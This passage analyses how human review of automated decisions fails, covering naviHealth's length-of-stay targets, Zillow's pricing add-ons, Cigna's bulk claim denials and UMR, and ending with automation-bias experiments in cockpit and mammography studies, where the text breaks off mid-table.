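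A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If case managers missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons, but the company would not apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

There are also good reasons to monitor how long patients stay. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping people longer than necessary, most patients would rather recover at home, and longer stays raise the risk of infection. One former case manager supported the tool for such reasons. In a 2022 paper, Optum executives reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20 per cent per episode of care. But that saving could come from cutting unnecessary days, necessary days or both.

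Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the company's account. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified. This shows that a medical director could use the prediction as part of the argument for ending care, but it happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and involved another insurer, so it does not show how physicians later handled UnitedHealth members' cases.

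The reply about company-wide data is also incomplete, because naviHealth could have derived the 1 per cent figure from that data and still have held individuals to it. The figure appeared in a document listing one case manager's goals for 2023, and the presentation tracked case managers' results against it month by month.

### Whether a target can prohibit an override

None of the targets that Ross and Herman describe forbids a case manager from extending a particular stay. She could give one patient several extra weeks and still meet her target if enough of her other patients recovered quickly. Whether the target prohibited overrides in practice depends on what happened to her when she missed it.

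If supervisors looked at the extra days, saw that the patients had needed them and took no further action, the target only prompted a check and did not prohibit extensions. That is roughly how the company describes it. If they marked the employee down anyway, the target worked as an allowance. The first few extra days did not affect her appraisal, but after that a justified extension hurt it as much as an unjustified one. Two patients with the same medical need could then get different treatment because one came up for review after the allowance had run out.

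The evidence about consequences comes mostly from former employees, who said they could be disciplined, and possibly dismissed, for missing the target even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three former case managers in that article to give her name, lost her job in the spring of 2023. She said naviHealth dismissed her for falling short of its goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. She might have been dismissed for the late paperwork alone.

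Lynch's best-known example is ambiguous too. A manager told her to ask whether a nursing home had trained a 78-year-old man to go up and down stairs on his bottom after knee surgery. The rehabilitation director thought the stairs were still unsafe for him, but Lynch herself said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

A target can change what staff do even if the employer rarely punishes anyone. According to Lynch and the other two, some case managers did not dare to ask for extensions at all. When staff stop asking, there are no refusals or disciplinary cases to count, and the low number of extensions looks like agreement with the tool. Workload also discourages requests, because arguing for an extension takes longer than accepting the predicted date. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week.

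naviHealth also prepared case managers for disagreement. A training document from soon after the takeover suggested how to answer a nurse who thought that a patient was not safe to leave. Case managers were to reply, in part, that the projections came from a comparison with similar patients across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. It is a fair question if a good answer leads to an extension. A case manager who has fewer than five days to share among 27 patients has a reason not to hear the answer.

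The documents show that the targets existed, and the testimony suggests that at least some case managers probably held back requests because of them. It is unknown how many patients lost care they needed as a result.

### The right to an individual assessment

Ending care on a predicted date may be unlawful even if nobody was disciplined. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), which Ross and Herman quote, a judge ruled that a nursing-home patient has a right to "an individualized assessment of his need for daily physical therapy". The government could not let the intermediaries that handled Medicare claims use blanket rules with no basis in law to deny claims that might be valid.

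Toby Edelman of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, who has represented Medicare patients for decades, argues that writing the algorithm into performance goals violates this ruling. She reads the case as prohibiting rules of thumb and considers these algorithms "much more than rules of thumb". naviHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually.

The arithmetic supports Edelman in one respect. When 27 patients share an allowance of extra days, each patient's chance of an extension depends partly on how quickly the other 26 recover, not only on his own case. But the quoted passage is about rules for denying claims, and naviHealth set this target for staff who cannot deny them. The legal question is therefore whether a physician's final review makes up for a referral that the target encouraged. It may if the physician reads the whole record with an open mind, but it is less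 likely to if he relies on the case manager's account, since the target may have influenced her recommendation. Since 2024, Medicare rules have barred insurers from ending this kind of care on the basis of a prediction alone.

### The Lokken lawsuit

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the article about the targets, the families of two dead UnitedHealth members sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the members, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. According to the complaint, as Healthcare Dive reported, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice. His family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later.

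The plaintiffs, who now include other members, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that patients win more than 90 per cent of their appeals. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed two of the seven claims to proceed: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing (*Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part*, 2025). He dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers make coverage decisions.

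He also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. They had alleged that UnitedHealth sent new denials to patients who won their appeals, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages to keep them out of court. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes such allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that any of this happened.

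The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, in which the company says that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court will ask whether the company kept that promise, a narrower question than whether it punished overrides. A nurse who refers a patient because she fears missing a target is still clinical staff, so UnitedHealth could conceivably win even if the former employees' accounts are accurate. However, the good-faith claim may give the plaintiffs some room to argue that such pressure matters.

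The two sides then disputed which records the company had to produce. UnitedHealth Group argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed on 9 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its case managers and the medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company must also produce its documents about nH Predict, including any about whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. Elkins did not require the tool's source code or underlying data, and she refused a request for the disciplinary files of all naviHealth employees.

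Elkins reasoned that changes in the company's practices after it adopted nH Predict in 2019 could be circumstantial evidence. She cited a Senate staff report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. The timing fits the plaintiffs' theory, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived together with its algorithm, so the increase does not show how much each contributed. Elkins left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for a later stage of the case.

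The personnel records may not show much about why people lost their jobs. In a sworn statement filed with UnitedHealth Group's memorandum, a personnel director said the files generally record a dismissal as a standard code, such as "involuntary", with no further explanation. The files do not include managers' notes and generally omit informal reprimands. Appraisal forms and the testimony of former staff may therefore matter more.

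In May 2026, Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to hand over the documents. In August, the company asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the request came more than a year late. The defence matters because one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the amount that members overpaid for insurance if the company did not provide the promised human review.

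Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a class of members. The parties must finish gathering factual evidence by 11 March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The rulings so far do not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its doctors.

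## When a later step overrules the reviewer: Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow's pricing analysts disagreed with an algorithm as a normal part of their work, unlike the case managers at naviHealth, who said they could get into trouble for it. But in 2021 Zillow changed its software to raise the analysts' prices before the company made an offer. It bought thousands of houses this way, and by November it was closing its home-buying business.

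### From the estimate to the offer

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. It publishes the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's value, for more than 100 million properties. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow aimed to earn its money from fees and related services such as mortgages, with little profit on the resale, so it had to buy many houses at close to the right price.

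Shareholders who later sued the company describe how it traditionally set that price in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022):

1. The Zestimate usually provided the starting value.
2. Pricing experts on Zillow's staff adjusted it, and computer models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
3. Zillow made the owner an initial offer.
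4. If the owner was interested, a team inspected the house, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer.

From February 2021, Zillow used the published Zestimate as its initial offer on some homes, about 900,000 by June. For those homes, any correction by a person had to come after the initial offer and before the final one.

A buyer of houses needs such corrections even if its algorithm is right on average. Suppose the algorithm overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Owners who know their homes well will tend to accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the buyer buys mostly overvalued houses. In February 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that homes whose owners turned Zillow down later sold within 1 per cent of its offers. Because that figure covered only homes Zillow did not buy,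 it gave little reassurance about the prices Zillow paid for the others.

### Project Ketchup

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, well short of its internal target. House prices were rising faster than its models predicted, so its offers were too low to tempt enough owners. The homes it did buy resold for more than it expected. Zillow had told investors that it aimed to keep its return on each home within 2 per cent of zero, but that quarter it made 5.49 per cent before interest. An unnamed former data scientist quoted in the complaint learned that the company had concluded it was making too much money on each sale and gaining too little market share. A senior vice-president called the situation "code red", according to a Wall Street Journal article that the complaint also quotes.

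Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, named for its aim of catching up with its largest rival, Opendoor. The Journal reported that the company had "retooled the system to raise the analysts' suggested prices" with automatic add-ons. One, the "gross pricing overlay", could add up to 7 per cent. Bloomberg reported that a process called "offer calibration" sometimes raised the software's price by tens of thousands of dollars.

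The shareholders' *Brief in Opposition* (Hagens Berman, 2026) dates the launch to March 2021, while the data scientist remembered several increases between May and July. The shareholders also allege that Zillow raised its final offers by planning fewer repairs and paying contractors less, which reduced the repair costs it subtracted.

Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. In August Zillow told investors that the second-quarter record was "a direct reflection" of, among other things, its progress in strengthening its pricing models. It had launched a new version of the Zestimate on 15 June, two weeks before the quarter ended. Owners could choose to complete the sale 7 to 90 days later, so the new version can explain little of that quarter's increase. Earlier refinements to the models may have helped, and the new Zestimate may have contributed to the third-quarter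 increase.

### What 7 per cent does to a $400,000 house

If an analyst prices a house at $400,000, a 7 per cent add-on raises the offer by $28,000. Zillow's stated tolerance of 2 per cent is $8,000 in either direction. The tolerance applies to returns and the add-on to the purchase price, but the two can be compared because every extra dollar Zillow pays reduces its return by a dollar. How much damage the add-on does therefore depends on how accurate the analyst's price was. The table shows returns as a share of $400,000.

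| How the original price compares with the market | Return without the add-on | Return with the add-on | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low, with the average return of early 2021 | +$21,960 (+5.5%) | −$6,040 (−1.5%) | Yes |
| Too low, with half that return | +$10,980 (+2.7%) | −$17,020 (−4.3%) | No |
| Right, so that Zillow breaks even | $0 | −$28,000 (−7.0%) | No |

The first row is the most favourable to Zillow's managers. While the company's models lagged behind the market by that much, adding even the full 7 per cent could have brought the average return back within the tolerance. But the same add-on became a serious overpayment once the market slowed or the models caught up.

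Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a hearing in the US Supreme Court, gives much the same account. The company made adjustments early on to avoid offering owners too little. Price growth then slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, and the adjustments pushed its purchase prices above what the homes later sold for. Zillow bought 15,341 homes in the first nine months of that year, 9,680 of them between July and September.

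Delays added to the cost. Some contractors refused Zillow's jobs because of the lower pay, and unrepaired houses piled up. Business Insider reported that holding a house cost the company about $225 a day, so holding one for 125 days would have added about $28,000.

### Warnings, closure and losses

Some employees complained in meetings and on the company's messaging system that Zillow was paying too much. According to the Journal, the company did little about most of these complaints, or answered that the model was doing what it should. That answer was true in the sense that the software was adding what managers had decided it should add.

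One employee told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives had wanted 50 to 60 per cent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said, according to a summary of the interview by the property news site Inman. Such a high acceptance rate was a warning that the offers were too generous, and managers could have acted on it without inspecting any houses. But an accountant described a general lack of concern as more homes sold at a loss. Zillow had planned to lose some money at first to gain market share.

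On 18 October 2021 Zillow announced it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it said it was closing Zillow Offers and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had yet to buy.

The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter. This is close to the $28,000 in the example, but that proves little because the average house may not have cost $400,000, the add-on was not always 7 per cent, and the slower market and the repair backlog also contributed to the losses.

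### Who or what got the prices wrong

When Zillow closed the business, its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. He said Zillow could not predict prices three to six months ahead accurately enough to make the business safe. The shareholders allege that managers overrode the pricing model to meet purchase targets and then credited the results to a better model. Current and former staff told Business Insider that the trouble had less to do with the algorithm than with overeager managers.

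The complaint relies partly on those newspaper articles, so it does not independently confirm them. It also draws on five unnamed former employees. Barton said that Zillow's pricing errors had reached 7 per cent in some cases, and Hagens Berman points out that this is about the size of the largest add-on. But the errors could have come from the add-on, the market or both.

None of these accounts supports the popular story that Zillow let an algorithm buy houses without human involvement. Even Zillow acknowledges "manual adjustments" to its pricing algorithms, which it presents as an effort to make the prices more accurate. According to the newspapers and the shareholders, managers overrode both the algorithm and the analysts who checked it. The algorithm was still part of the problem, because the low prices it produced early in the year led managers to intervene.

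The lawsuit is unlikely to establish why they did so, because it is about whether Zillow misled investors, not whether the add-ons were sensible. Shareholders filed it on 16 November 2021. According to the case history in Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a judge refused to dismiss the suit in December 2022 and allowed it to proceed as a class action in August 2024. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the class in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

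On 28 October 2026 Zillow said it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the class action (Stempel, 2026). The agreement still needs the court's approval, which Hagens Berman (2026) said it would seek. If the court approves it, the trial due to start in September 2027 will not take place, and there will be no finding about why managers raised the prices.

### What became of the analysts' judgement

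Suppose the algorithm values two houses at $400,000 each. An analyst accepts the first value but reduces the second to $380,000 because the house stands beside a motorway. The software then adds 7 per cent to both, so Zillow offers $428,000 for the first house and $406,600 for the second. The second offer is higher than the $400,000 the analyst rejected as too high. For Zillow to offer $380,000, she would have had to enter about $355,000, which is less than she thought the house was worth.

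Her review still has some effect, because Zillow offers $21,400 less for the house by the motorway. At the hypothetical insurer's claims desk, the reviewer's decision had no effect, because the overnight program restored the denial. Zillow's analyst can still influence the difference in price between houses. Her job is to confirm the price, but she can no longer ensure that Zillow pays what she thinks either house is worth.

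The reviewer's override is available, since she sees the house in time and has a working control, but it is ineffective because the software raises whatever price she enters. No manager therefore has to prohibit it by setting her a target or threatening her with discipline, as naviHealth's managers allegedly did. More training or more time per house would not help, because the problem is in a later step that she does not control.

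The add-on moved the decision to a later stage, where nobody reconsidered the value of the individual house. A team inspected each house before the final offer, but only to estimate repairs. Giving the analysts the last word would have fixed this, but it would not have helped them see that the whole market was slowing down.

If managers knowingly chose to lose money to gain market share, some of the overpayment was company policy, and the analysts' review did not fail by allowing that part. But a policy of accepting small losses for a time does not explain why the company went on to overpay by so much that it closed the business.

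### Whether a blanket adjustment is an override

The add-on meets the literal definition of an override, because managers decided to replace the algorithm's prices with higher ones before any offer went out. But they did not look at the individual houses. Once the add-on was in the code, the software applied it automatically, so the owner received the output of an altered automated system.

One way to tell an override from an adjustment is to ask whether different facts about the house would have led the person to act differently. The analyst would have left the second price alone if there had been no motorway, so the analyst's change is an override. A manager who sets an add-on for thousands of houses would have set the same one with or without the motorway, so that change is better called an adjustment. US immigration officials also made an adjustment when they removed the release recommendation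 from their risk tool, because the change applied to everyone and they made it without examining any person's case.

Adjustments can be useful when a model lags behind a rising market and all its prices share the same error. An analyst who looks at one house at a time may never notice the error, but managers with the company's sales figures can see it and correct every price at once. However, a uniform increase also raises offers on houses the model has overvalued, whose owners are the most likely to accept.

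Counting adjustments as overrides would also make the override rate meaningless. If the software raised every price, Zillow could report a rate of 100 per cent even if nobody had examined a house.

An override also applies to a single case, whereas an adjustment stays in effect until someone removes it. Managers who make an adjustment need to keep checking whether the reason for it still holds. Zillow's managers had a dashboard, updated daily, that showed the number of offers made, offers accepted and homes bought. In the spring those numbers were too low, and managers raised the prices. By the summer purchases were rising fast, which was the aim of Project Ketchup, so managers could see the same numbers as a sign of success.

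## When the reviewer signs without examining the case: Cigna's bulk denials

At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, company doctors made the final decision on whether to refuse payment for certain tests, but former employees say the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Zillow's analysts, by contrast, examined each house but lost control of the price afterwards.

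If so, this was nominal review. The doctor is allowed to decline to sign, but the override is ineffective because she does not know what she is signing, so wrong denials get through. Nominal review differs from a prohibited override because nobody forbids her to examine the case, and from automation bias because she forms no judgement that the system could bias. If two patients' records were swapped, a reviewer with automation bias might still notice, while a nominal reviewer would sign the same denials as before.

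### From the list to the letter

The US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and has used it for more than a decade.

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary.
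2. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it in a batch to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the batch electronically, and Cigna sends out the denial letters.

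One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

Cigna disputes this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's lawyers say that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approve a denial, but the lawyers' list does not include the patient's medical record.

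### What a workload can prove

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February that year.

At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 claims take about 40 hours, or one working week. At five minutes each, they would take about 10,000 hours, but January and February contain only 1,416 hours, including nights and weekends.

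Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, but the number of claims is informative without it. If the medical director did nothing but review claims for 40 eight-hour days, she had 320 hours. The table shows how many claims she could have examined in that time.

| Time needed to examine one claim | Most she could examine in 320 hours | Smallest share of the 121,000 left unexamined |
|---|---|---|
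| 5 minutes | 3,840 | 97% |
| 1 minute | 19,200 | 84% |
| 30 seconds | 38,400 | 68% |
| 9.5 seconds | All of them | None |

The same test works for any reviewer. Her working hours divided by the time a proper examination takes give the number of cases she could have examined, and any she signs beyond that number have had only a nominal review. The test doesn't require watching her work or asking what she was thinking. Its result can also hold despite large errors in the data. If the Cigna reviewer had signed only a tenth of the 121,000 claims, she would still have had just 95 seconds for each.

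The test can't prove that a review was real, since a reviewer with ten files a day may not read any of them. Its result also depends on what counts as an examination. A reviewer might compare two codes with a familiar policy in nine seconds, so the count alone does not refute Cigna's account of what its doctors do. But it shows that they could not have read the medical record in more than a small share of cases.

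### What it costs to look

Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a medical claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor review it, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about the same. Muney said Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such claims than to review them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test, and it estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, so the plan would have lost money if Cigna had spent $200 on a proper review of each one. Cigna added the test, although it had noted the risk of "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation.

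Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. For the nerve test, that would mean 890 appeals a year. Even if every appeal succeeded and cost $200 to handle, about $2.1 million of the saving would remain. At that rate, appeals are also a poor way to find errors in the list, because most patients who are wrongly denied never appeal.

Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose health plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney was certain that PxDx had improved Cigna's own finances. Both could be partly right, since employers are more likely to hire an administrator that holds down costs.

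### Scorecards and four-minute decisions

Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx claims they had handled. The company also measured their speed on harder cases, which they were supposed to review one at a time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that gave each kind of task a "handle time", which was four minutes for most requests to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while several former medical directors understood it as a maximum.

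The reporters found that they could reproduce the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors on the dashboard by multiplying the number of cases by the time allotted to each, then dividing by the hours worked. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each case, when four are allotted, completes 48 cases in an eight-hour day and scores 40 per cent.

In October 2020 Cigna told Debby Day, who had worked there for nearly 15 years, to raise her score to at least 70 per cent or risk dismissal. To reach 70 per cent, a doctor handling only four-minute requests would have to complete 84 a day, spending less than six minutes on each. Day said she was slow because she checked the nurses' work. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury.

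naviHealth's target measured extra days of care, so it counted against case managers who disagreed with the prediction. Cigna's dashboard measured time, so a doctor who spent ten minutes on a file lost the same amount whether she approved or denied the request. It discouraged examination more than disagreement. However, Day and another former medical director said that denying was also quicker, because the nurse had already written the wording and the doctor could "click and close".

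Cigna replied that it had never heard the phrase, that it forbids rubber-stamping, and that denials take longer than approvals. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and did not tie pay to handling times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager listed transaction volume among the factors that decided pay rises and bonuses.

### If the rule is right, why read the file?

On its page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna (2023) defends PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 fairly cheap procedures, and says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way. It also says that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the check takes place after treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for what it refuses to pay.

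The harm is therefore usually smaller than when an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, although some patients get a bill. But the medical directors have little effect on how quickly claims are paid, because they see only those the software has declined to pay. If the 94 per cent figure applied in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. Cigna could pay the other 4.7 million just as quickly no matter how long its doctors spent reviewing the rest.

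Cigna's better argument is that PxDx finds only claims the company has a right to deny. A doctor who read the whole file would reach the same decision more slowly, as long as the list includes every condition that justifies the test and the code describes the patient accurately.

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test "medically necessary and appropriate", and Cigna then paid.

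Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. ProPublica does not report which code van Terheyden's doctor submitted, so it is unclear whether the list left out his condition or the code misdescribed it. If the code was wrong, resubmitting with a different one might have fixed the problem. Either way, his records contained a good reason for the test, which the code check missed. Cigna's lawyers say that medical directors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the test was necessary, so facts beyond the original codes can change the decision. But reading the file does not guarantee a correct decision. The second Cigna doctor cited the records and still got it wrong, and experiments show that attentive reviewers also miss errors.

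A single case can't show how often the list is wrong. If it were wrong for 1 per cent of the 300,000 denials, 3,000 patients would have lost money they were owed. Finding them with five-minute reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than eight hours of a doctor's time for each mistake, over bills of a few hundred dollars. This is a reasonable argument against reading every file, but it supports paying the claims or openly automating the denials, not putting a doctor's signature on them. Cigna more likely uses the signatures because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

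### Reassurance without protection

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes an automated system look good by mentioning a human while leaving out uncomfortable facts about the system. They ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing.

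Neither Cigna nor the reporters have published how many flagged claims the medical directors decided to pay. Without that number, the signature is evidence that a doctor was involved, but not that she protected anyone.

The signature may even do harm, because a patient who believes that a doctor considered her case and found the test unnecessary has less reason to appeal than one who knows the claim was denied because two codes did not match. Van Terheyden, who had medical training, distrusted his letter because its wording was vague. Cigna says its letters give the specific reason for the denial and explain how to appeal.

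### The same denials without a doctor: UMR

UMR, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, processes claims for employers that fund their own health plans. In its *Complaint* (2023), the US Department of Labor accused UMR of denying two kinds of claims in bulk.

UMR allegedly checked emergency-room bills for about 371 plans against a list of diagnosis codes and denied any bill without a listed code, with no further review. The law required it to consider whether a "prudent layperson", someone with average medical knowledge, could reasonably have thought the symptoms were an emergency. A man with severe chest pain may meet that standard even if the hospital finds only indigestion, so checking his final diagnosis against a list can't determine whether he met it, even if the software applies the list accurately.

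The department also alleged that UMR denied every claim for urine drug screening from August 2015 to August 2018. UMR began paying for screenings in emergency settings after finding that 98 per cent of emergency-room denials were overturned on appeal. People with strong claims may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could have been lower. Still, anyone who read a few dozen of these files would probably have noticed the problem much sooner.

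UMR's patients had no override available before the denial because the rule took effect without human review. At Cigna, a named doctor could stop a denial before it took effect, but if she signed without examining the case, patients were no better protected than UMR's.

UMR settled without admitting wrongdoing. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) requires it to ensure payments of at least $20.25 million, including $68.85 for each eligible drug-screening claim and up to $103.27 more for patients who prove that they paid more. UMR also agreed not to use either policy again unless the law changes to allow it. It can charge the claim payments to the employers' plans, which would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them, but it must pay the administrative costs and a separate penalty itself. The court had approved the deal by 20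 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025).

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its medical directors used PxDx. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, so he made no finding about what the doctors did.

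Drozd let claims proceed for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan in its members' interests. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. So the patients might win on the ground that no doctor made the decision, even if they never show that Cigna should have paid for the tests.

The judge also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, whose complaint included a refused ultrasound (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Patients can evidently find it hard to tell which process led to a denial.

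In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". The admission matters more than what PxDx is called, because the plans reserved decisions about medical necessity for a medical director.

Cigna also argues that the patients cannot sue as a class because the circumstances differ from claim to claim. This is in tension with its argument that the codes are enough to identify claims it may deny, although Cigna could reply that the differences lie in the codes and coverage policies.

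Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent a class, with written arguments about it continuing until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The lawyers are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, and questioning those witnesses could establish how many flagged claims Cigna's doctors ever decided to pay.

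## When the reviewer examines the case and still misses the error

The second Cigna doctor to consider Nick van Terheyden's blood test cited his medical records and still upheld a wrong refusal. In psychology experiments since the early 1990s, people checking a machine's work have also regularly missed errors that people working without the machine catch.

These researchers divide the mistakes into two kinds. A person commits an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when the claims reviewer reads a file and signs an unjustified denial. She commits an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. If the software fails to mark a file as urgent, she may not notice that the patient is still on intravenous antibiotics.

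### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

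Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

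The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. They would have been better off without it only if each error it caused was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each error it prevented.

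The students underestimated the aid, so blind faith in it does not explain the results. They thought on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some possible remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" with every instruction made a difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

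### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
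|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

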